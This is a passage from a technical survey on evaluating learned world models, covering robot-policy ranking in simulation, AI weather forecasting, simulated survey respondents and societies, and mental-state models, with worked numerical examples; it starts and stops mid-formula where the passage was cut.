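$$\text{COD}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(\hat z_H^{(1)}, \hat z_H^{(2)})\big].$$

A COD near zero means the model's predictions barely change when the action changes. This is a fault unless the change of action makes no real difference, as when a robot pushes harder on a cup that is already against a wall. A high COD is not evidence that the predictions are right, because the formula uses only predictions, not real outcomes. Suppose a longer push really moves a cup 2.0 cm further to the right.

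| Model's prediction for the longer push | COD | Error against the real change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm further right | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 5.0 cm further right | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 cm further left | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All three models are wrong. COD favours the second, although the first is closer to the truth. It would not help to look for a COD of exactly 2.0, because the third model has the right distance in the wrong direction. The last column comes from a better measure, which subtracts the real change from the predicted one:

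$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (\hat z_H^{(1)} - \hat z_H^{(2)}) - (z_H^{(1)} - z_H^{(2)}) \big\rVert.$$

This requires someone to carry out both action sequences from the same starting state. The states also need a shared unit such as centimetres, since distances in two models' latent spaces are not comparable. If a model adds noise to its rollouts, even two rollouts of the same plan will end in different places and give a positive COD. Averaging the final states of many rollouts before comparing them reduces this problem.

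### Visual quality and control in closed-loop tests

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures what the world model contributes by keeping the planning method the same and changing the model. The agent compares generated videos of several plans, acts on the best one and looks again. All the environments are conventional simulators. In one task, the agent moves around a building to identify an object that it first sees partly hidden or from a bad angle. In another, it has to find the spot shown in a picture. The table gives success rates for an agent whose starting plans come from a vision-language model.

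| World model | Identify an object (551 episodes) | Find a pictured spot (144 episodes) | Robot arm tasks (200 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| SVD, as released | 57.7% | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| SVD, after training on actions | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Wan2.1, as released | 58.3% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| Wan2.1, after training on actions | 62.6% | 45.1% | – |

The video models helped with looking and navigating but barely helped control the arm, where the best result was four extra successes in 200 episodes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think this is because contact and the arm's own movements are harder to predict than a change of view. With a weaker starting policy, the arm's success rate rose much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, though some of that gain may come simply from having several plans to choose from.

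Two networks that imitate human preferences scored visual quality. The controllability score measured how closely a predicted picture matched what the agent saw after the same action. Success at identifying objects rose with controllability, but a high visual score did not guarantee success. The controllability score is broader than its name suggests, because a prediction can differ from the real view if the camera turns too far or if the model puts the wrong furniture behind a door. An exception was Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that takes only text commands and had no extra training on actions. It achieved the best result on this task, 64.8%.

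Raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 also raised success with SVD from 53.4% to 61.0%. Model exploitation would have lowered success as simulations increased, but 11 simulations may be too few to find many of the model's errors.

Benchmarks from 2026 also found that models with better visual quality do not necessarily perform better on control. In *WorldArena* (2026), commercial generators such as Veo 3.1 had the best visual scores but showed limited improvement on measures relevant to robots. *WanderBench* (2026) tested how well eight models follow camera commands, and found that models with better visual quality tended to follow them less well. The model with the best camera control had the lowest visual quality. This may be partly because a camera that hardly moves reveals little new scenery for the model to generate, so ranking by appearance favors models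 that don't move the camera as commanded.

### Cheaper substitutes for task success

Closed-loop tests are slow, so developers look for quicker scores that predict their results. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that one such score, the error in predicting a single step, did not track planning performance reliably. Cutting this error by 93% in one environment improved planning less than cutting it by 0.3% in another. The test started each prediction from the true previous state, so it could not detect errors that compound over several steps. It may also have covered many transitions that a planner never uses.

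*VIScore* (2026) proposes a score for world models used in planning. The score depends partly on whether the model can reach goals and whether a planner can exploit its mistakes. Across several tasks, it correlated with planning success at 0.88. On a cube-gripping task, however, models with higher scores tended to succeed less often. Success on that task depends almost entirely on whether the gripper gets hold of the cube, which the score does not measure.

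Zhang, Terver and colleagues ran into a similar problem with H-JEPA. They had judged its plans for a real robot by comparing them with a human operator's path, and they checked this measure in simulation. Across 99 versions of the planner on a drawer-closing task, closer paths tended to close the drawer further. In a grasping task, every plan whose path was too far from the expert's failed, but so did most of the plans that stayed close enough. This kind of score can therefore rule out bad plans, but a good score doesn't show that a plan will succeed.

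### Ranking robot policies in simulation and in reality

A developer may also use a world model to decide which of several policies to release. To test whether this works, researchers measure each policy's success rate inside the model and in a reference environment, then compare the two sets of results.

They usually report the Pearson correlation, which measures how nearly the simulated and real rates lie on a straight line. Another common measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which shows how serious the ranking mistakes are. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies,

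$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulation reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j].$$

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in the real world, and a simulation estimates 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulation reverses the order of the second and third, whose real success rates are only 5 points apart, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. The correlation between the real and simulated rates is 0.91. Both figures look good, and the simulation does identify the best policy. But it underestimates every success rate by 20 to 30 points, so a developer who requires a simulated success rate of 75% before release would wrongly reject that policy.

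Google DeepMind's robotics team ran one of the larger comparisons between simulated and real robot trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) covers eight versions of a policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials with a two-armed robot. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict the views from four cameras as the robot moved. It also edited the starting pictures to add a new background, a distracting toy or an unfamiliar object, then set up the same scenes in reality. The simulation ranked the policies well in familiar scenes, but its success rates were lower than the real ones.

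For the strongest policy, the simulation also ranked the kinds of scene change by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. That correlation covers only four kinds of change, and with so few points even a correlation of 0.9 could easily arise by chance. The policies were hardest to rank when the robot had to handle an unfamiliar object, because they all did badly. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

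Quevedo and colleagues' system, later published as *WorldGym*, uses a vision-language model as the judge instead. PaperNotes' summary of the later version gives a correlation of 0.78 between simulated and real success rates.

Studies from October 2026 report both much better and much worse agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over the same 90 real sessions each. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared its model with a physics simulator on three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against the same physics simulator, with each policy making 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks.

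| Study | Reference | How the policy acts in the simulation | What the correlation covers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | Replays recorded actions | 6 policies | 0.98 |
| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | Replays recorded actions | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | 0.94 (ranks) |
| *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* | Real robots | Reacts to generated video | 3 policies on 17 tasks | 0.61 to 0.69 |
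| *WorldFailBench* | Physics simulator | Reacts to generated video | 5 policies, separately for each task | −0.31 to 0.60 |

Chance differences between runs do not explain the low figures in the last row. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran the same policies twice in the physics simulator, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.94.

### Why the results differ so much

Replaying recorded actions is an easier test of a world model than letting the policy react to the generated video. If the gripper missed the cup in the original session, the recorded movements may include another attempt to grasp it, which helps the model infer that the first one failed. The recorded actions also stay the same when the generated video contains an error. In a closed-loop test, one wrong frame can lead the policy to a different action and then to a situation that never arose in reality.

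Combining tasks can overstate how well a simulation agrees with real results. Suppose policy A actually succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. A simulation gives 80% and 10% for A, and 90% and 20% for B. Across the four pairs, the correlation is 0.96, but the simulation ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks. The correlation is high because the simulation reproduces the difference in difficulty between the tasks, which doesn't help in choosing a policy. *WorldFailBench* avoids this problem by calculating the correlation for each task separately and then averaging the results.

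The choice of policies also matters, because six very different policies are easier to rank than six successive versions of one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the model. Results from the first version of the study by Quevedo and colleagues support this concern, as the world model tended to underrate policies whose actions resembled its training data and overrate those whose actions did not.

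Other world models are too optimistic overall. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested two models with three policies, and both models made the tasks look easier than they were on a real robot. Each policy was tried only five times per task on the real robot, so the study's rankings are uncertain. The baseline in *DreamTrue* sometimes showed a failed grasp as a success. Extra training on the effects of different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Because some simulators are too strict, some too generous and some both, developers cannot apply a standard correction.

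The judge can introduce its own errors, even on real video. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checked its automatic judge on 48 real episodes, half of them failures. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes.

### Right result, wrong failure

A simulation can get a policy's success rate right but show the policy failing for the wrong reason. If the real robot drops a cloth but the simulated one reaches for the wrong object, an engineer may try to fix the robot's understanding of the task when the problem is its grip. *WorldFailBench* therefore also compares where and why policies fail.

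In one task, the robot has to arrange blocks by size. In the physics simulator, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of attempts and failed while placing it in 16%. In Nvidia's DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. Across all tasks, none of the seven models had a correlation above 0.10 with the simulator on which policies fail at which stage, while repeat runs of the simulator reached 0.90.

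Zhang, Tang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that cause a large drop in success rate. In one case, a policy always succeeded when a bottle stood at one angle and always failed when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Five of the seven models predicted no decline, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Overall, the models understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons. Some of this is a selection effect, because the researchers picked changes that were large, and even a model with purely random errors would usually understate those. But repeat runs of the physics simulator reproduced the changes almost exactly, so most of the shortfall must come from the models. A developer who relied on the models would think the policy was much less sensitive to the bottle's angle than it is.

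A benchmark's ranking of models also depends on how it combines outcome accuracy and video quality. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 2,989 paired trajectories on eight tasks and 324,000 simulated segments, with about 20 to 30 segments per complete episode. People gave each episode 3 points for the right outcome with good video, 2 for the right outcome with poor video, 1 for the wrong outcome with good video and 0 for the wrong outcome with poor video. A model that always produces good video but gets the outcome right half the time averages 2 points. A model that always gets the outcome right but produces poor video has the same average, although it is far more useful for choosing a policy.

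Ma and colleagues found that staying faithful to the robot's actions over long rollouts mattered more than short-term visual realism. Their model beat the strongest competitors by 14.9% on the benchmark's main measure, but they designed both the model and the benchmark.

### One kitchen benchmark at three levels

The same benchmark can test different capability levels, depending on what the tester asks the system to do. Chu and colleagues illustrate this with RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

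At level 1, the model predicts the gripper's next position from the current state and an action. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. A model can do very well on this test without predicting what happens to a cup that the gripper touches.

At level 2, the agent carries out a whole task, such as picking up food, placing it in an appliance and heating it. As it works, the tester moves an object or blocks a drawer. The scores are the overall success rate, the share of actions with catastrophic results, and how often the agent recovers from a disturbance. This test is much closer to real use, but a failure may come from the planner rather than the world model. Saving the model's forecasts would show whether it predicted that the blocked drawer would stay shut.

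At level 3, the agent fails repeatedly in an unfamiliar kitchen and has to learn a lasting lesson, such as that one type of handle needs a grip from above. The tester then checks whether the lesson helps in later attempts. An improvement may show only that the agent's policy is better. To show that the agent has revised its world model, the tester would also need to check that it now predicts when a sideways grip will slip. Regression tests in the old kitchens would show whether the update had made anything worse. Chu and colleagues' own table of benchmarks lists RoboCasa as supporting only the first two levels, so the level 3 version is a proposal rather than an existing test.

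### Success over longer horizons, and calibration

A single success rate doesn't show how far ahead a model can predict reliably. Suppose agents using one model succeed in 95% of five-step tasks and 40% of fifty-step tasks, while agents using another succeed in 85% and 75%. The first model would score higher on a benchmark with only five-step tasks, but the second would be better for a robot doing a long task such as clearing a kitchen. Chu and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, and note that most benchmarks report only one length. Long tasks are harder even for an agent with perfect forecasts, so the graph should include results from an exact simulator, where one exists, for comparison.

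*WorldRoamBench* shows that two models that look almost identical in a short test can differ widely within a minute. As rollouts grew longer, HY-World 1.5's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 74.7%, while LingBot-World 2.0's fell only from 98.1% to 94.1%.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a planner looked. When the planner relied only on its own predictions, it succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step ones. When it observed the real outcome and replanned after every step, those figures rose to 30% and 52%. Longer rollouts helped in both cases, even though they gave errors more steps to compound, because a five-step rollout often ended too far from the goal to be informative. A researcher who looked only at prediction error would have had reason to choose the shorter rollouts, which led to fewer successes.

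Calibration is a separate requirement. If a model gives 100 plans a 90% chance of success each and only 70 succeed, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, even if it ranks the plans correctly. This error matters when an agent has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose a successful lift is worth 1 and a broken cup is worth −4. At a 90% chance of success, the lift is worth 0.5 on average, but at 70% it is worth −0.5, so the agent would do better to leave the cup alone.

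### A minimal evaluation package

Chu and colleagues propose a standard set of evidence for developers to publish with their results, which they call the Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package. It has five parts:

- Exact versions of the environment and the tasks.
- Logs of every observation, action and response, in enough detail to replay a failure and find its cause.
- An automatic classification of failures. The survey's categories are compounding error, confusing different states, ignoring actions, exploitable mistakes, and poor calibration under distribution shift.
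- Statistics that show how much results vary, with confidence intervals as well as averages.
- A statement of which level 2 conditions the test covers.

According to Chu and colleagues, developers already have tools for the logs, versions and statistics, but need new ones for automatic failure classification and the mapping to level 2 conditions. If a robot that moves cups dropped one, the package would let an outsider replay the drop and see whether the model had predicted the slip.

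The interquartile mean, one of the recommended statistics, could hide the most serious failures because it discards the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. If a robot completes 95 of 100 runs perfectly and smashes something in the other five, its interquartile mean is still perfect. Chu and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that reach each score and would reveal the five accidents. The package doesn't explicitly require a comparison with a reference environment, so a developer could publish all five parts for a policy that had run only inside the world model.

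### What researchers rarely measure

According to Chu and colleagues, intervention sensitivity receives the least attention of the three level 2 conditions. Most benchmarks check whether the predicted future is good, but don't change an action to see whether the prediction changes correctly. Tests of self-revision are even rarer and hardly exist outside automated science.

Another gap is that the ranking studies mostly test whether a simulation correctly orders existing policies, rather than policies that developers trained or selected inside the simulator. A developer who tries 1,000 policies in the world model and keeps the highest scorer runs a greater risk of model exploitation, where a policy scores well by taking advantage of the model's errors. Good agreement on six ordinary policies is little evidence about a policy chosen this way.

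The benefit of a simulation also depends on what the developer could have learned without it. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 70% and another has a rate of 60%. If the developer runs 20 real trials of each and breaks ties with a coin toss, the better policy comes out ahead about three times in four. A simulation that costs as much as those 40 trials has to identify the better policy more often than that to be worth using. The ranking studies mostly report correlations, which don't show whether a simulation meets this standard.

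## Simulated weather and simulated people compared with the record

A robotics team has to pay for every real trial that checks its simulation. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts for free, because the weather arrives within days and instruments all over the world record it. Simulations of people are harder to check because much of what matters is in people's heads, so researchers usually have to run a survey or an experiment to get data for comparison.

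### Forecasting six hours at a time

A conventional weather model computes the motion of the air from physical equations on a supercomputer. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS, which takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now (Pinnington, 2026, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*). A ten-day forecast is therefore a rollout of 40 steps.

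ECMWF first trained AIFS to predict single steps, using the ERA5 reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, and then trained it on rollouts of up to 72 hours. Both ERA5 and the starting state for each new forecast still come from combining observations with a physics-based model.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast also moves in six-hour steps. According to Pinnington's timeline, it dates to December 2022 and is about as skilful as ECMWF's physics model. GraphCast gives a single forecast, whereas DeepMind's later GenCast generates many possible futures, which forecasters call an ensemble. All the members of an ensemble can come from one model. If 15 of 50 members show a heatwave, the forecast probability of a heatwave is 30%.

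### Results in daily use

AIFS went into operation in February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors were typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics model for forecasts several days ahead. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength.

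A different learned model predicted cyclone strength better. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the average of DeepMind's ensemble with the center's official forecasts.

| Region | Storm's path | Storm's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better up to 3 days ahead | Official forecast better at 12 hours and 4 days, otherwise similar |
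| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 2 to 5 days ahead | DeepMind the best single model up to 2 days, regional physics models better after that |

The official forecasters could consult the AI models, so the comparison is not between the models and people working without them. The official forecasts also predicted rapid strengthening, one of the most dangerous things a hurricane can do, better than the models did.

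The best-known success of that season was the forecast of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica with winds of 185 miles per hour. According to Michigan Public (2025), the models disagreed about its path a week before landfall, and DeepMind's correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength. A single storm chosen afterwards is much weaker evidence than a season's average, and the averages for 2026 are good but less striking. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) shows that, up to September 6, DeepMind's model predicted strength about as well as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models did better than both.

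### Heat beyond the local record

Zhang and co-workers (2026) tested learned models on record-breaking weather, where a network trained on past weather might be expected to fail. The models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that much of this underestimation came from comparing different kinds of forecast.

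Suppose a city's record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. A network that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, so it will never forecast a record here, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. A single run of a physics model produces one possible day, so it will forecast a record half the time. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) rescored the older single-forecast models with a measure of how much useful information their forecasts contain. By that measure, GraphCast generally beat the physics model on monthly records.

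Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, using land temperatures from 2022. They tested two learned models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and the newer WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble. Three days ahead, the learned models' squared error in the probability of record heat was 21% and 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. A simple statistical correction to the physics ensemble lowered its share of such misses just as far, but the corrected ensemble forecast about 40% too many records.

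The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather contained about 796,000 local heat records in 2022, and ERA5 contained about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the physics ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead. When the reference was thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, although about half of the station records were hotter than every member of either learned ensemble.

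A record value may also be common in the training data, because Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever a place exceeded its 1979–2017 maximum for that month and hour. A temperature that breaks London's record can be common in Seville. The study is good evidence that learned models can forecast local records, but we can infer little from it about how well they forecast heat that no place has yet experienced.

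### Accurate forecasts with the wrong causes

In 2025, AIFS began forecasting rain day after day at certain points, including one in the English Fens, even under cloudless skies. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces this to an unphysical link in which the network predicted rain from wet soil, although it is rain that wets the soil. Pinnington adds that the fault appeared after a change to the physics system altered the soil moisture in the starting data. ECMWF retrained the network with soil moisture given a hundredth of its previous weight, and the false rain disappeared.

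The repaired model had about the same overall skill as the faulty one, so the mistake had barely affected the usual scores. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) describes a similar weakness. When ECMWF next upgraded the physics system that supplies the starting data, the old AIFS's temperature errors rose by up to 20%. The developers had to retrain it on the new data before version 2 was released in May (ECMWF, 2026).

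Climate research makes the problem more serious, because it asks what would happen if people changed something. Over the past century, the seas have warmed while carbon dioxide has risen. Suppose a model predicts the change in land temperature, $\Delta L$, from the change in sea temperature, $\Delta S$, and in carbon dioxide, $\Delta C$:

$$\Delta L = a\,\Delta S + b\,\Delta C.$$

A simple model might calculate the change in land temperature as $a$ times the change in sea temperature plus $b$ times the change in carbon dioxide. If all three have risen by the same amount, in suitable units, then any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1 will fit the historical data perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. But their predictions differ if the sea warms by 4 units while carbon dioxide stays fixed. The land then warms by 4 if $a = 1$, warms by 2 if $a = 0.5$, and cools by 2 if $a =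 -0.5$.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of ACE, a learned climate model from the Allen Institute for AI, simulated the past 80 years accurately but wrongly predicted that land would cool if the seas warmed uniformly. The researchers ran new physics simulations in which carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days while the seas warmed steadily. A model also trained on these simulations could separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, using about 25% less training data than its predecessors.

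In *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) improved an emulator's counterfactual predictions without running new simulations. They held carbon dioxide constant inside the network and added its known direct effect on the atmosphere separately. This lowered errors by 18–32% in the hardest tests. The method works only if scientists already know how the changed factor first enters the system.

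Both groups checked most of these answers against physics simulations, since nobody has observed the Earth under such conditions. The learned models also differ from one another. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) warmed the seas by 2°C and 4°C in several of them, and only some predicted the extra warming over land that physics leads us to expect.

A hurricane forecast can be useful without intervention sensitivity, the ability to predict how an action will change the outcome. A family deciding whether to leave the coast needs only an accurate forecast, because leaving does not change the storm's path. A government that changes a tax is trying to alter the behaviour it wants to predict, so it needs a model that can predict the effect of that change.

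### Simulated survey respondents

The simplest way to simulate a person is to describe them to a language model and ask it to answer as they would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested this on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on social attitudes, played games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

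The researchers then gave a language model different information about each person and counted how often it chose the same survey answer as that person. They withheld the answers it had to predict. The last column below shows each result divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
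|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for scoring 85% on the relative scale, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Basic facts about a person barely improved on that guess, while the interview added ten percentage points of real accuracy.

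A simulation can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's own consistency is not a true ceiling on accuracy. Suppose someone is undecided and answers "yes" 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers will agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but a simulation that always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time. A score of 100% on the relative scale would therefore not mean that the simulation had captured everything about the person.

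Survey accuracy tests forecasting, but the five experiments are more informative about interventions because they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. With the fullest information, the simulation ranked the five effects well by size (correlation 0.92, though five points are very few) but exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. With only basic facts, the factor was 8.2, and the simulation showed a significant effect in one experiment where the real participants showed none.

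The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If a simulation overstates the effect by a factor of 4.9, a planner who relies on it will recruit only about 1/24 of the participants needed.

Predictions were less accurate for the money games. Interviews did not improve them, and they were no more accurate than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulated players were also more inclined than real people to maximise their earnings.

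### Simulated societies

Researchers can also let simulated people talk to each other. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with a memory of past events. Over two simulated days, the researchers tracked how news spread about a party and an election. The share of character pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. The researchers had no real town to compare it with, so the experiment could show only that the behaviour was believable.

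Later simulations are much larger. AgentSociety has more than 10,000 agents, and its developers used it to try out a universal basic income. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists other uses, including persuading people to accept vaccines and forming teams at a job fair.

Simulating more people does not necessarily add variety. When Park and colleagues gave their model only basic facts about each person, the simulated answers had 70% of the spread of real ones. Supplying interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%. The simulated people's opinions were also more closely linked, so their politics predicted their other views better than real people's politics do.

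Conversation between agents may narrow the range further. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that behaviour may lose its initial diversity and become uniform in long simulations. Small shifts can add up. If each agent moves 5% of the way towards the group's average opinion in every round, the spread falls to 36% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Real groups sometimes reach agreement too, so convergence is an error only if it is faster or more complete than in the real group. The evidence for this drift is weaker than the evidence that agents vary too little at the start.

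Another difficulty in checking a simulated society against a past event is that the language model may have been trained on accounts of the event and may repeat what happened instead of predicting it. Weather researchers can hold back a year of data from training, but removing every mention of an election from a language model's training text is much harder.

### Modelling what people believe

Some researchers want the world model to represent minds explicitly. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) defines a mental world model as one that covers beliefs, goals, intentions and emotions. If someone moves a woman's mug to a cupboard while she is looking away, she will look for it where she left it, but a model that tracks only objects will predict that she goes to the cupboard.

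The system in *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) uses a language model to write down the physical situation in a scene and what each person believes and wants. It then works out what one of those people can observe, and simulates the physical and mental results of six actions that person could take. Finally, it scores each action on whether the person would choose it and whether it is physically possible and socially appropriate.

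Researchers tested eight language models on 448 written, illustrated or filmed scenes. The models averaged 63.3 out of 100 when they answered directly, 74.6 when they first reasoned in writing and 87.9 with the full system. People scored 98.5. Removing beliefs and other mental states lowered the full system's score to 75.8, and removing the physical side lowered it to 71.4. When the researchers replaced one stage at a time with correct information, correct predictions of how the scene would change helped most.

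The comparison supports tracking beliefs separately, but the scenes' writers chose the right answers rather than taking them from records of what anyone did. People scored 98.5 on these scenes, so they found the answers almost obvious, whereas Park and colleagues' participants agreed with their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. Real behaviour is probably much harder to predict.

The scoring also makes some real behaviour impossible to predict. The system is supposed to pick the person's most likely action, but it marks down rude actions and gives illegal or unsafe ones a value of zero, so it could never predict a theft, however likely.

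Another weakness is that the system predicts the physical and mental results in parallel. If a robot hands someone a cup, the person may catch it or drop it, and their mood will depend on which happens. A parallel forecast could pair a smashed cup with a pleased owner. *SocialDreamer* (2026) avoids this by predicting the physical result first:

$$P(\text{physical}, \text{mental} \mid s, a) = P(\text{physical} \mid s, a)\;P(\text{mental} \mid \text{physical}, s, a),$$

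where $s$ is the present situation and $a$ is the agent's action. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes another addition, which carries a person's state of mind forward from one event to the next. With either addition, a researcher can still check a predicted belief only by asking the person or by watching what they do.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can feed a bank run. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers plan to withdraw their money, and every ten points in a published forecast persuade another 5% to do so. If $p$ is the published share, the share who actually withdraw is

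$$f(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p.$$

If the bank keeps its forecast secret, 10% of depositors withdraw, so a forecast of 10% is correct. Publishing that forecast leads 15% to withdraw. The only published forecast that comes true is 20%, because $f(0.20) = 0.20$, where $f$ gives the share who withdraw after a forecast is published. But publishing it doubles withdrawals from 10% to 20%, so the most accurate published forecast does more harm than publishing nothing. Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict.

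A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa*, Google DeepMind's account of its own product, credits the early warning with helping Jamaican officials to coordinate evacuations. The forecast could not change the hurricane's path, so comparing the predicted path with the real one is a fair test. A forecast of deaths, however, would look wrong if it led people to leave and fewer died as a result.

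Tests on past data miss this effect because the people in the data never saw the forecast. A developer who expects people to see a social forecast has to model their reaction to it, or measure that reaction by publishing the forecast to some groups and not others.

### Should governments try policies on simulated people?

The case for testing policies on simulated people is that real trials are slow and expensive, and a bad policy can harm the people in the trial. A simulation lets officials compare dozens of versions of a policy in an afternoon and look for groups who might misunderstand or resent it. *Conditional Endorsement*, for example, simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. The ranking of Park and colleagues' five experiments gives some reason to think such comparisons can be roughly right.

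Governments also need to know how large an effect is. Suppose a $2 reminder letter persuades one extra person in 100 to claim a benefit, so each extra claim costs $200. A simulation that exaggerates the effect fivefold would put the cost at $40. Dividing every simulated effect by five would not solve the problem, because the exaggeration varies between experiments, and if the simulation shows an effect where none exists, division only makes it smaller.

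Averaging over many simulated people cancels their independent errors but not the biases they share from running on the same language model. If true support for a policy is 50% and the model leans six points in favour, a society of 10,000 agents will report about 56%, with a margin of error of one point. Adding agents makes the wrong answer look more certain because it shrinks the margin of error without reducing the bias.

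Basic income is particularly hard to simulate. Its effects depend largely on whether people work less when they receive money, and interviews failed to improve Park and colleagues' simulations of choices about money. A simulated society may still help identify which consequences to look for, but it is poor evidence of how many people would give up their jobs.

Critics also worry that simulations will misrepresent minorities. In Park and colleagues' study, survey accuracy differed fairly little between racial groups, by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, though all the participants were American adults who took part in English. A stronger objection is that a simulated citizen cannot complain, vote or raise a problem that officials did not think to simulate. Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because consultation also gives people a say in decisions that affect them.

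The most defensible use of simulated people is to decide what to try on real people. A ministry could simulate 20 versions of a reminder letter, write down the predicted effect of each, and send the best two and the existing letter to randomly chosen households. It would learn which of the three works best and, by comparing the results with the predictions, how far to trust the simulation next time.

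## Case reports of systems that revise their own models

An evolver works out why its predictions were wrong and corrects its own model. A ministry that writes down its predictions before sending out test letters can see afterwards where its simulation was wrong, but its staff still have to do this work. Most of the evidence about evolvers comes from case reports, in which developers describe what one laboratory, robot or program did.

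### Three kinds of revision

Chu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can change. Its parameters can take new values, as when a robot lowers its estimate of friction for smooth cups. It can gain components, such as extra memory or a separate network for soft objects. Or it can gain hypotheses that the old version could not express. They describe this last change as moving from not knowing which of $k$ explanations is true to recognising that the true one is not among the $k$.

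The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists protect the hard core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. Chu and colleagues compare a network's learned parameters to those outer assumptions and its architecture to the core.

A system also has to decide which part to adjust, and a small calculation shows why a failed prediction cannot settle that. Suppose a two-fingered gripper holds a cup as long as

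$$2\mu F \ge W,$$

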